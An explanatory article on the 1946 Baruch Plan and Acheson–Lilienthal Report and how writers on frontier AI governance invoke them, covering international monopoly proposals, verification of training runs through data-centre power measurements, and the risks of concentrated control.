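# The Baruch Plan in proposals for international control of frontier AI: who invokes it, who rejects it and why

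## What did the United States propose in 1946, and what became of it?

The United States presented the Baruch Plan, a proposal for the international control of atomic energy, to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority (ADA), would have owned or managed every activity that could lead to a bomb. The United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, would eventually have given them up. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms, the negotiations stalled, and both countries went on to build large nuclear arsenals.

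Since 2017, writers on the governance of artificial intelligence have often returned to this episode. Some take it as a model for developing advanced AI jointly or for putting the computing power behind it under international control, while others take it as evidence that states cannot negotiate any such arrangement. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain that the episode attracts interest because it is an unusual case in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology, and influential people in the only state that had the technology seriously considered giving up its monopoly.

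The plan came in two versions. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to draw up proposals, and the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study what safeguards the United States should want. Acheson's committee passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks they produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Byrnes published it that March as a basis for discussion. Bernard Baruch,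 a financier whom President Truman had picked to represent the United States in the UNAEC, then revised it, and his version became official policy.

### Why the consultants distrusted inspection

The consultants began with a treaty to outlaw the bomb, enforced by inspectors, as most people did in 1946, but unanimously gave up the idea. Atomic power and bombs require the same ore and much the same plants, so an inspector who finds a working plant must still establish what its owners intend to do with the product before he can call it a violation.

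Inspection would take many people. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, a type of factory for enriching uranium. The inspectors would have to watch individual workers as well as meters and accounts. Barnard and colleagues doubted that good people would want the job, because it offered a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They also expected inspectors to fall behind the science, which would leave them unable to search for factories that worked on principles they didn't know.

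The consultants gave more weight to the political objection. If states could run dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give it a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants called national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty" and thought that inspectors could not make up for it, however great their technical ingenuity.

The consultants still wanted inspection, but they wanted to reduce what inspectors had to look for. If only an international body may lawfully mine uranium, any national mine is a violation, and nobody has to determine what it is for. The same goes for a reactor that makes plutonium. Other states are warned when a country opens a mine or starts building a reactor, long before it has a bomb. The consultants thought that the whole chain of work from mine to bomb was too big for any country to hide.

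This reasoning relied on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. In 1946 geologists also believed that rich deposits occurred only under very special conditions, so there seemed to be few places to watch. That belief held up less well, because prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it, as Wu (1972) points out in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress.

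### What the ADA would have run, and what states would have kept

Barnard and colleagues counted an activity as dangerous if it solved, or with small alterations could solve, one of the main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, and building the weapon. The ADA was to take over all such work. It would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium (a metal that can yield bomb material once there is some uranium to start with). It would have run the mines and refineries, held the stockpiles, and built and operated the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, like the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the ADA could have done research on atomic explosives. The consultants saw that this last power might look strange in a peace plan, but argued that an agency that stopped studying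 bombs would soon fail to recognise a new way of making one.

States and private firms would have kept the rest, under licence. They could have used radioactive tracers in medicine and science, run small research reactors and, after some years, operated power stations of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. The ADA would have owned the fuel and leased it to them. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would come from the ADA's own plants as a by-product, and the other half would be open to competition.

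Much of this freedom depended on "denaturing", which meant mixing the fuel with something that made it unusable in bombs but still usable in reactors. The consultants admitted that a capable country could reverse the process. They guessed that a state would need two or three years to make a small number of weapons from the diverted fuel of one power reactor. Baruch told the UNAEC that the public had overrated the method, and Wu found 25 years later that nobody had yet shown it to work in practice. Denaturing was probably the weakest technical point in the scheme. But the consultants expected the boundary between safe and dangerous work to change, and they gave the ADA the job of revising it.

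The consultants accepted that the ADA could not defend its plants if a state seized those on its own soil. A United Nations guard, they wrote, "could be little more than a token". The ADA's charter would therefore contain a plan for spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those within its borders, others would have similar facilities within theirs and the seizure would bring no lasting advantage. Stockpiles of bomb material would stay as small as sensible engineering allowed. The safeguard is odd because it ensures that, if the arrangement breaks down, the main powers can all begin making bombs from roughly the same position. But it also addressed a complaint that the consultants thought fair, which was that as long as every such plant stood in the United States, other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes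 of their own.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the ADA and most of its functions, sometimes in the consultants' own words. At a press conference, the President said that Baruch had stated American policy at his direction (Truman Library, 1946). Baruch's speech differs from the earlier report mainly on punishment and private business (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

The consultants had described how a violation would give the alarm and had left the response to other nations, "alone or in concert". Baruch wanted a treaty that fixed penalties in advance, as swift and certain as the parties could make them. He listed the offences:

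- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material fit for one;
- seizing a plant or other property that the ADA owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the ADA's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without its licence, or in breach of one.

Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could veto penalties, including those against itself. Baruch proposed to remove that power for atomic energy only: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He estimated that once the ADA had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which he argued left no time for a long debate in the Council.

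The change affecting private business was less conspicuous. The consultants wanted the ADA to conduct all uranium mining itself. Baruch's speech proposed giving it "dominion" over raw materials, with controls that varied by deposit and as little interference as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Wu traces this to a mining engineer on Baruch's staff, who doubted that anyone could manage all the world's sources, and to mining executives, who told Baruch that an international owner would upset wages and have tremendous difficulty managing the mines. A later American memorandum proposed that the ADA own all the uranium and thorium mined, but allowed the mines themselves to stay in national hands.

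Baruch also asked for an early survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The consultants too had made raw materials the ADA's first task and had wanted its geologists to have access to any region, so this was less of a departure than it may sound.

### The order of the steps

Neither version required the United States to disarm first. The consultants envisaged a transition in which the ADA took over raw materials, then production plants, and finally explosives. American officials would also release knowledge in stages: some theoretical facts during the talks, most of the remaining science once the ADA existed, industrial know-how when it was ready to build plants, and the design of the bomb last. The consultants left the timetable to negotiation. Acheson's committee wrote in a covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed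 the plan or when the ADA began operating. It would have to stop at some later stage, but the committee gave no date.

The last step in Baruch's plan would begin only once states had agreed on a system of control, the system was working effectively and punishments were in place. States would then stop making bombs and dispose of any they had under the terms of the treaty, and the ADA would have full information on producing atomic energy.

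Barnard and colleagues openly told their American readers that, under this order, there would be plants on American soil throughout the transition, and that if the effort collapsed halfway, the United States would be better placed than any other country to make weapons. Acheson's committee thought the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year effort by as much as a year. But the consultants expected the American monopoly to end anyway. They wrote that opinions differed on how soon other countries would catch up, but that it was generally admitted that the situation would change profoundly over the next five to twenty years.

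Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order of the steps. A convention would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing ones within three months, and a system of supervision would follow. He also opposed any weakening of the veto.

### The vote of December 1946 and the Soviet bomb

The UNAEC approved its first report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) cabled the result home the same day, and Truman gave the same count in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. The report followed the American proposals on most points. It recommended a treaty under which no permanent member could veto the control agency's work, but it did not require the agency to own the mines.

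The UNAEC could only make recommendations, so its vote did not put the plan into effect. Evatt (1946), in *Evatt to Chifley*, explained two days before the commission's first meeting that it consisted of the members of the Security Council plus Canada. Its report went to the Security Council on 31 December 1946, and the Council, unable to agree, sent the matter back in March 1947. The UNAEC adopted a second report that September, with the Soviet Union voting against it, and a third in May 1948, which recorded an impasse. The Soviet Union did not use its veto until the summer of 1948, when it blocked a Security Council resolution to approve all the reports. That autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in a non-binding vote of 40 to 6, and in November 1949 it agreed to suspend the talks.

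By then the United States had lost its monopoly on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, according to a US government chronology posted online by the advocacy group ICAAD. Historians still argue about why the plan failed, though Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes to explain the failure.

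### Terms from the AI debate

Writers who apply this history to AI use several technical terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people across nearly all intellectual work. Compute is the chips and computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOP it takes.

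## How did the Baruch Plan enter writing about AI, and what is it used to show?

The Baruch Plan entered writing about AI as one historical example among several. Nick Bostrom mentioned the plan and the Soviet refusal in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (Allen and Chan, 2017) compares how the US government managed earlier transformative technologies (nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber technology and biotechnology) to find policies that would keep the United States in the lead while limiting catastrophic risks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of how scholars use nuclear history, cites Allen and Chan for the idea that a transformative technology can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable.

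In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) asked more narrowly how countries racing to build advanced AI might escape the race. The agenda listed the failure of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan as an episode to study, along with the successful efforts that led to the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. In an article that refers back to the agenda, Dafoe warned that such lessons might not transfer well, because AI involves different countries, private companies and broader interests.

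Dafoe then took up the question with Waqar Zaidi, a historian. Slides by Dafoe (2019) give an early version of their findings, and the first lesson listed is that scientists can be politically powerful. The finished 2021 paper lists that lesson sixth and puts the surprising reach of radical proposals first. Zaidi and Dafoe asked whether powerful people would set aside their narrow interests when humanity's survival might depend on their decision.

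In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) studied the years before the plan, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first test in 1945, for what they could teach people who expect powerful AI soon. Later writers used the proposals of 1946 for opposite purposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) asked which forms of governance could cope with new technologies with military uses, and revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation RAND, used the plan as an example of what to avoid.

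### The nine lessons

Zaidi and Dafoe drew nine lessons from the years 1943 to 1951:

1. Proposals that would normally look naive or extreme can become official policy.
2. People support or oppose international control for different reasons.
3. Policymakers who put national power first may support it, and it may not become policy without them.
4. Secrecy and security will be central to the debate.
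5. Public opinion will probably have a strong influence.
6. Technical experts can shape policy, though their opponents may call them naive.
7. Governments muddle through, with poor information and short-term aims, more than they follow a grand strategy.
8. States find it difficult to agree on a workable scheme.
9. Attempts to cooperate carry strategic, diplomatic, political and technological risks.

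The paper's tenth section, missing from this list, is about preventive attack. While the United States alone had the bomb, several American generals favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting one. Support for international control did not always go with a wish for peace. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities.

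An op-ed in the *Financial Times* discussed Zaidi and Dafoe's paper. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, reprints the paper's first lesson in its compilation *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*.

### How a radical proposal became American policy

In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt, which argued that only international control could prevent an arms race. Their meeting mainly gave Roosevelt reason to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk, though Bohr left believing that he had made an impression. Winston Churchill thought Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" for discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens.

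Twenty-three months later Baruch presented international control to the United Nations as American policy. Zaidi and Dafoe trace the steps in between. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, and the chemist James Conant suggested international inspection in September 1944. In November 1945 Bush gave Byrnes the first plan to proceed in stages, which would have ended with the United States converting its bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes had taken a hard line towards the Soviet Union, but he adopted a modified version of the plan after he found that the bomb gave him no advantage in negotiations.

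The proposals were extreme for their time. Even the new UN Charter did not bind states so tightly or reach so far into their territory, and nobody made comparable proposals for any other weapon in the 1940s. Zaidi and Dafoe name two conditions that make such ideas acceptable: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics. In 1946 many people expected the next major war to destroy whole cities, and the Second World War had just discredited ordinary politics. Governments were also founding new international bodies, and the atomic scientists had organised to lobby.

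The war had at least as much to do with this as the bomb did. Without the war, there would have been no general settlement for a new authority to fit into. The episode therefore shows that a feared technology can bring radical ideas into government when politics is already in upheaval. It is much weaker evidence that fear of a technology alone would do the same.

### Support from people who expected little

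The third lesson concerns "realists", Zaidi and Dafoe's term for policymakers who see international relations in terms of power and national interest. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the bomb), put the realist view to Congress in January 1946. He argued that either the world must have an enforceable ban on atomic weapons or the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most" of them.

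Realists had reasons to back negotiations even if they doubted they would succeed. Talks pleased voters, and if they failed, the United States could blame the Soviet Union. Byrnes set up his committee partly to keep atomic policy inside the State Department, away from Congress. Baruch and his advisers thought their plan was the most the United States could safely offer. They preferred no agreement to a weaker one, since they expected the country to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. Truman seems to have been genuinely attracted to international control at first, but he lost interest by the middle of 1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan.

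Historians have to infer these motives, and they disagree about Baruch's. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock for the view that he designed the plan as propaganda. They add that vanity, a wish to limit the risk to the United States and concern for private business may have motivated him.

People who were not cynics also changed their minds. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, opposed giving the Soviet Union atomic information without a real concession in return. By July 1945 he wanted to make cooperation depend on a freer Soviet political system, and in September, just before he retired, he proposed a covenant with Moscow that asked for no such reform. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that advocates of idealistic policies should look for officials who are about to leave office, since these officials can leave a legacy at little personal risk. Oppenheimer, who had drafted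 much of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, stayed committed about a year longer than Truman, but by the middle of 1947 he had given up and asked the new American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

For AI, this means that a government's endorsement of international control is weak evidence that it would accept the sacrifices involved. A better test is what it offers to give up in the first stage. Baruch's plan required the United States to give up little at that stage.

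### What secrecy did to the debate

From November 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb. He believed this partly because he was trying to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the trust set up to do this controlled 97% of world output. But he treated the effort as a state secret, so others could not examine one of the main reasons for his estimate.

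Bush and Conant thought in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the physicist Leo Szilard expected the Soviet Union to find the ore it needed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, secrecy rules stifled all three, and Groves won arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. Truman took his belief in a long American monopoly directly from Groves. The Soviet test came less than four years after Groves began giving his usual estimate. The error mattered to the negotiations because a government that expects to be the only one with a weapon for twenty years has little reason to make concessions.

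The military was poorly informed too. A war plan of January 1946 named 17 Soviet cities as targets and called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven bombs. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him the true size of the stockpile in 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe admit that secrecy sometimes helps, because it can let leaders make conciliatory gestures that a nationalistic public would punish, as in President Nixon's approach to China. Their evidence against secrecy is strongest for cases where one official both controls the information and argues for a policy. Groves was inconsistent about secrecy. He supported publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb was made, in August 1945, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed.

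Ord objects to relying on secrecy because secrets leak. Hatz reports that Ord uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving work on AI safety until shortly before powerful AI arrives. In this argument, even a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas, and rival teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for safety research. Ord's worry about secrecy differs from Zaidi and Dafoe's, but the United States had both problems in the 1940s. Its own planners did not know how many bombs it had, while the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing information from the project to the Soviet Union.

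### What a single episode can teach

Zaidi and Dafoe attach a warning labelled "n=1" to all nine lessons. The lessons rest on a sample of one, which is weak evidence of how often such schemes fail, and a single large shock could have changed the result. One historian has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. If that had led to an agreement, writers on AI might now be citing 1946 as proof that international control works, although the technology and most of the politics would have been the same.

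They recommend instead studying how decision makers in the episode responded to information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. The episode has only one outcome to observe, but many meetings, memoranda and changes of mind. A reader can follow how Groves's control of information affected war plans, estimates of Soviet progress and the President's expectations, then ask whether anyone holds a similar position in a government's AI programme.

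This is sensible advice, but it doesn't remove the problem. The same few people took part in most of those meetings, so the observations are not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe also say that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, so their account of how governments deliberate is mostly about Washington. And the warning is in slight tension with their own view that the plan would have failed in all but radically different circumstances. If that view is right, the outcome was less accidental than a sample of one might suggest.

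### Does AI need to resemble the bomb?

Many critics say AI is too unlike nuclear technology for the comparison to be useful. Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare the two. Hatz found them by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with nuclear terms, then searching their references for more. The works had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear technology or its history. Hatz excluded works that did not engage enough with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or argued for extending existing law to particular uses of AI.

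Hatz sorted the works by the problem they addressed: the early development of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety regulation. The Baruch Plan is a fairly small part of the nuclear analogy. It comes up mainly under early development, where Hatz lists five works. Of the 43 works, only Zaidi and Dafoe's has the plan in its title.

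Hatz finds that authors do more with nuclear history than copy its policies. They also borrow its concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), for instance, adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter one another from seeking dominance through superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure. Authors also draw cautionary lessons from nuclear history and use it to widen the range of policies people will consider. Hatz argues that these uses require only "some minimal commonality" between the technologies, not a close resemblance.

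Hatz's selection of works probably favours this conclusion, because it would have excluded a critic who argued that the analogy was misleading but recommended nothing. The argument can still be judged on its merits, and it holds better for some uses of the analogy than for others.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Several authors doubt that a similar agency could monitor AI, because software is harder to track than nuclear material. In this case, as Hatz says, the lesson comes from the difference between the technologies.

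Writers also use the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. They infer that rivals will not regard an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. This argument does not require AI to resemble the bomb, but anyone who uses it has to defend the assumption that today's rivals view a permanent disadvantage as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

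Using the Baruch Plan to widen the range of policies people consider requires the least supporting argument. The 1946 proposal is enough to refute the claim that no major power would ever propose to put a decisive technology under international ownership, whatever the technology. It doesn't show that such a proposal is likely for AI. That argument would need the conditions that Zaidi and Dafoe describe, a disruptive technology and a political crisis. It would also have to account for the plan's cynical supporters, since a government that proposes radical control may not be willing to accept it.

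In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) asks which of four histories would be the best guide: nuclear technology, the internet, encryption or genetic engineering. The answer depends on which of these technologies AI turns out to resemble. The nuclear model would fit if AI posed serious risks of broad harm, took substantial resources to acquire and relied on physical assets that governments could monitor. Governments would also have to agree on the danger, and Vermeer doubts that speculative or ambiguous risks could produce that consensus.

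If AI posed minimal risks, Vermeer would look to the internet as a guide instead. If it were dangerous but easy to develop, Vermeer would look to genetic engineering, where scientists in the 1970s paused certain experiments until they had agreed on restrictions. Encryption is mostly an example of failed control, because American export restrictions did not stop cryptographic software from spreading.

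Vermeer's history of nuclear governance goes from the American monopoly to the Soviet test of 1949, and then to the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which most states renounced nuclear weapons. It leaves out the negotiations of 1946. This is understandable in a search for models, since the Atomic Development Authority proposed in the Baruch Plan was never created and so has no track record to study.

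### From the 1940s to later institutions

Hatz sees a wider shift in the same direction. Early studies often examined the uncertain years of the 1940s, while more recent ones frequently turn to the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and arms control. Hatz links the shift to the rapid development of AI, which now looks more like a technology states already have to manage than a distant discovery. Hatz also suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it.

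The trend holds, but with exceptions. Edward Geist drew on nuclear arms control to discuss military AI in 2016, and Matthijs Maas did so in 2019. Later work also continued to discuss the proposals of the 1940s. Boudreaux and colleagues contrasted the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they think became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues used both as models. They proposed an adapted version of the treaty that would limit the proliferation of advanced AI and share its benefits, but they also argued that new technologies might require control on the scale envisaged in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, even though states would have to give up much of their sovereignty. Hatz completed the review in August 2025, so it does not show whether the trend continued in 2026.

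## Why might an international monopoly be easier to police than national AI programmes?

The case for reviving the Acheson–Lilienthal idea is largely about inspection. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* that an international monopoly on the most powerful AI would need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty that let several states keep their own programmes within agreed limits. The reasoning comes from the 1946 Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Once only an international body may do the dangerous work, an inspector need not judge its purpose, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal".

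The purpose of an AI project can be at least as hard to establish as that of an atomic plant. Emery-Xu and colleagues begin with Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug company whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules, though they had no interest in making them. Within a few hours they had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many molecules predicted to be far more toxic. An inspector in their computer room probably could not have told this search from ordinary drug research.

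### Two data centres

Two data centres in rival states could look alike from outside even if one were training a model to forecast the weather and the other a model to find weaknesses in a rival's military networks. Both could have 20,000 chips of the same type, the same cooling plant and the same power supply.

Suppose a treaty lets two states train large models but forbids models for attacking other countries' networks. Inspectors would have to examine the data, the code and probably the finished model to learn what each data centre is training, and a general-purpose model might serve both permitted and forbidden purposes anyway. The states would also resist inspections that expose their secrets. The openness that proves a state is complying may also make it less secure. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency-security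 trade-off and consider it the central political challenge for some AI agreements.

Under an international monopoly, only the international body could carry out large training runs, so both data centres would be in breach. The inspector could report them without reading any code, by showing that a large training run is taking place and that the international body is not running it. A third building with the same equipment might only be using a finished model to answer users' requests (inference). That would be lawful, so the inspector would still have to tell training from inference.

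The drawback of this simplification is that it outlaws the weather model along with the cyberweapon. It also doesn't strictly depend on a monopoly. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that a flat ban on computation above a set amount is easier to police than rules that separate good uses from bad ones. If a treaty banned large training runs everywhere, inspectors would have the same simple question to answer. The advantage of a monopoly over such a ban is that the work can continue somewhere, so states do not have to give up its benefits.

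A smaller advantage is that an international AI laboratory could choose sites and equipment that are easy to audit. The consultants expected the Atomic Development Authority to design its own plants this way, and even to leave some ore deposits alone because they would be hard to audit. The laboratory's staff would also be among the first to know if a new method made smaller training runs dangerous.

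### Can an inspector tell that training is under way?

Recent experiments suggest that an inspector could often detect a large AI training run from a data centre's power use. About once a second during such a run, the chips switch from calculation, which takes a lot of power, to communication, which takes less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter that reads this pattern from outside the operator's control. When the operator did not try to hide the training, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96% of runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. The best concealment they found still failed at least 87% of the time over a full day. In small-scale tests, it also required about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computation to reach the same result.

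This matches the question an inspector would ask under a monopoly. The meter detects a regular cycle, which does not reveal what the model is for. But other equipment with a similar cycle can also trigger it, and the researchers had no measurements from a real data centre.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that a single chip drew during permitted work and used software to flag anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, if an operator manages to train a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, the monitor may miss later training and give no sign that it has failed.

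Emery-Xu and colleagues feared in 2024 that reliable detection might be impossible. Harack and colleagues, including Trager, were more hopeful a year later. They judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computation, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This estimate used deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. They also thought that states could already verify agreements to pool AI resources, since joint institutions usually give members enough information to confirm that nobody is misusing their contributions.

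That helps a monopoly, which would need both kinds of check, but it also weakens the argument for creating one. If inspectors could soon verify compliance with detailed rules inside national data centres, states would have less reason to give up their own programmes to make inspection easier.

### The four options

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the monopoly with three other ways to govern military uses of AI. They expect professional norms and national standards to help with civilian risks, but not to restrain states competing for power.

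Under non-proliferation with norms of use, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+, a few powers keep the technology, stop it from spreading and agree on rules for its use. They compensate everyone else, for example with access to AI services. This option has the strongest precedent, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Checking what crosses borders is less intrusive than checking what happens inside a country, and some measures, such as American export controls on chips, don't need the other side's consent. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth country to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

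Regimes in which a club of states restricts a technology tend to erode. Excluded states resent the division into haves and have-nots, firms want to export, and powerful members overlook violations by their friends. The most serious weakness is that members can still race one another. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, each gained fairly little from an extra warhead. But if a more capable AI system always brings a further advantage, members of an AI club will keep taking risks to get it.

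Under intrusive monitoring, states and firms keep developing AI, but within limits that others can verify. States might enforce the limits themselves, or an international agency might have the power to block large training runs. This would deal with dangers that arise during development, whoever the developer is.

Its main weakness is the lack of precedent. Emery-Xu and colleagues list arms control treaties since 1868 and find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no real system of verification. Its members could rely on nuclear weapons instead, and the Soviet Union violated it anyway. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once the technology began to look workable. The finding depends heavily on the condition about substitutes, since the list also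 includes the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has intrusive inspections. Emery-Xu and colleagues also worry that limits would keep rivals close together, leaving more countries on the verge of a breakthrough and tempted to cheat.

Under an international monopoly, one body controls the most advanced AI, and all countries that accept its rules share the benefits. The proposed MAGIC consortium is an example. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a monopoly could prevent an arms race, reduce suspicion and simplify inspection. States might still refuse to give up so much sovereignty, as they did in the 1940s, and they would ask whether a rival could cheat.

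One actor could come to dominate AI without any international agreement. A firm or state might pull ahead because of economies of scale, or use a temporary lead to make its position permanent. Rivals with no hope of catching up would have less reason to cut corners on safety. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States could control frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term, if strong export controls and very strong cybersecurity preserved its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find dominance by one actor the most ethically troubling option, but consider it "perhaps not unlikely". The United States could have tried to dominate the world while it alone had the bomb, and they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever develops transformative AI.

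They conclude that it is too soon to know which option would work best. In their final section they call NPT+ the most feasible multilateral option, although they write in the abstract that it is too early to judge even that. The choice depends on whether the incentive to take risks levels off, how good verification becomes and how much scrutiny great powers will accept. They recommend work that would help in several of these futures, such as developing ways to track advanced chips.

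### Copied models, cheaper training and ordinary chips

A ban on unauthorised training does not stop anyone from running a stolen model. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues recognise that software is easy to copy and steal, and that an AI system costs far more to train than to run. When they wrote, training a leading model cost about $100 million, while each use might cost a few cents. An inspector looking for large training runs would find nothing wrong at a data centre running a stolen model.

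Stolen model weights can be copied, unlike stolen uranium or plutonium. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest keeping training methods secret and giving users access to advanced AI only through a remote service. Both measures would make theft harder, but neither would help once someone had the weights. They concede that if even modest AI could help small groups make biological weapons, a monopoly at the frontier would not be enough, and some form of global verification would be necessary. The monopoly therefore makes it easier to police the production of new models but does much less to police the possession of existing ones.

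Falling computing requirements also make it harder to distinguish large training runs from small ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that in computer vision, better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a model every six months. At that rate, a run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 156 in three years and about ten in five. Any treaty threshold would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to visit smaller and smaller sites. Developers can also use fewer chips by training for longer.

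They reply that the most advanced systems continue to need more computation even as older capabilities become cheaper. If economies of scale keep growing, the monopoly's lead might discourage anyone from trying to compete. They suggest that the United States and the European Union could together get so far ahead that other great powers would give up. That would require a much bigger lead than the United States has now over China, which Finke (2026) puts at about seven months in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. A project that left China out would also look more like a Western bloc than an international monopoly. Even a long lead would deter only those who want to be first, because a group that wants one dangerous capability can still get it while years behind.

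Civilian uses create a further problem because the same chips can both train and run AI models. Emery-Xu and colleagues object to NPT+ on the grounds that states will not accept restrictions on the chips advanced AI needs if their economies depend on them. The objection also applies to a monopoly. A monopoly's designers could let states keep chips for ordinary services, but states could then use any large data centre for forbidden training. The consultants rejected a similar arrangement for plutonium reactors in 1946.

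Atomic energy depended on uranium, which gave its planners an advantage that AI negotiators lack. Barnard and colleagues wrote in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or another common material. Advanced chips fall somewhere between uranium and clay in how easy they are to control. Very few companies can make them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, so it is easier to count new chips as they leave the factory. But once chips are in ordinary use across the economy, their presence doesn't prove a violation, whereas under the international monopoly the report proposed, a national uranium mine would have been a violation in itself.

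Under Emery-Xu and colleagues' proposal, states could keep some chips and continue writing code and analysing data, as long as nobody could create transformative AI without the monopoly. This is a reasonable compromise, but inspectors would have to watch how states used their chips, and much of the simplicity promised for policing a monopoly would depend on tools like Kimpson's.

### Who would control the monopolist?

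The most obvious objection to an international monopoly is that it concentrates power. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the organisation might seize power for itself, or that a state or group of states might capture it and shut others out of the benefits. They expect countries in the Global South to hesitate before trusting richer ones with such an institution. International bodies also tend to reflect the balance of power at the time they were founded, so rising states may come to see their rules as unfair.

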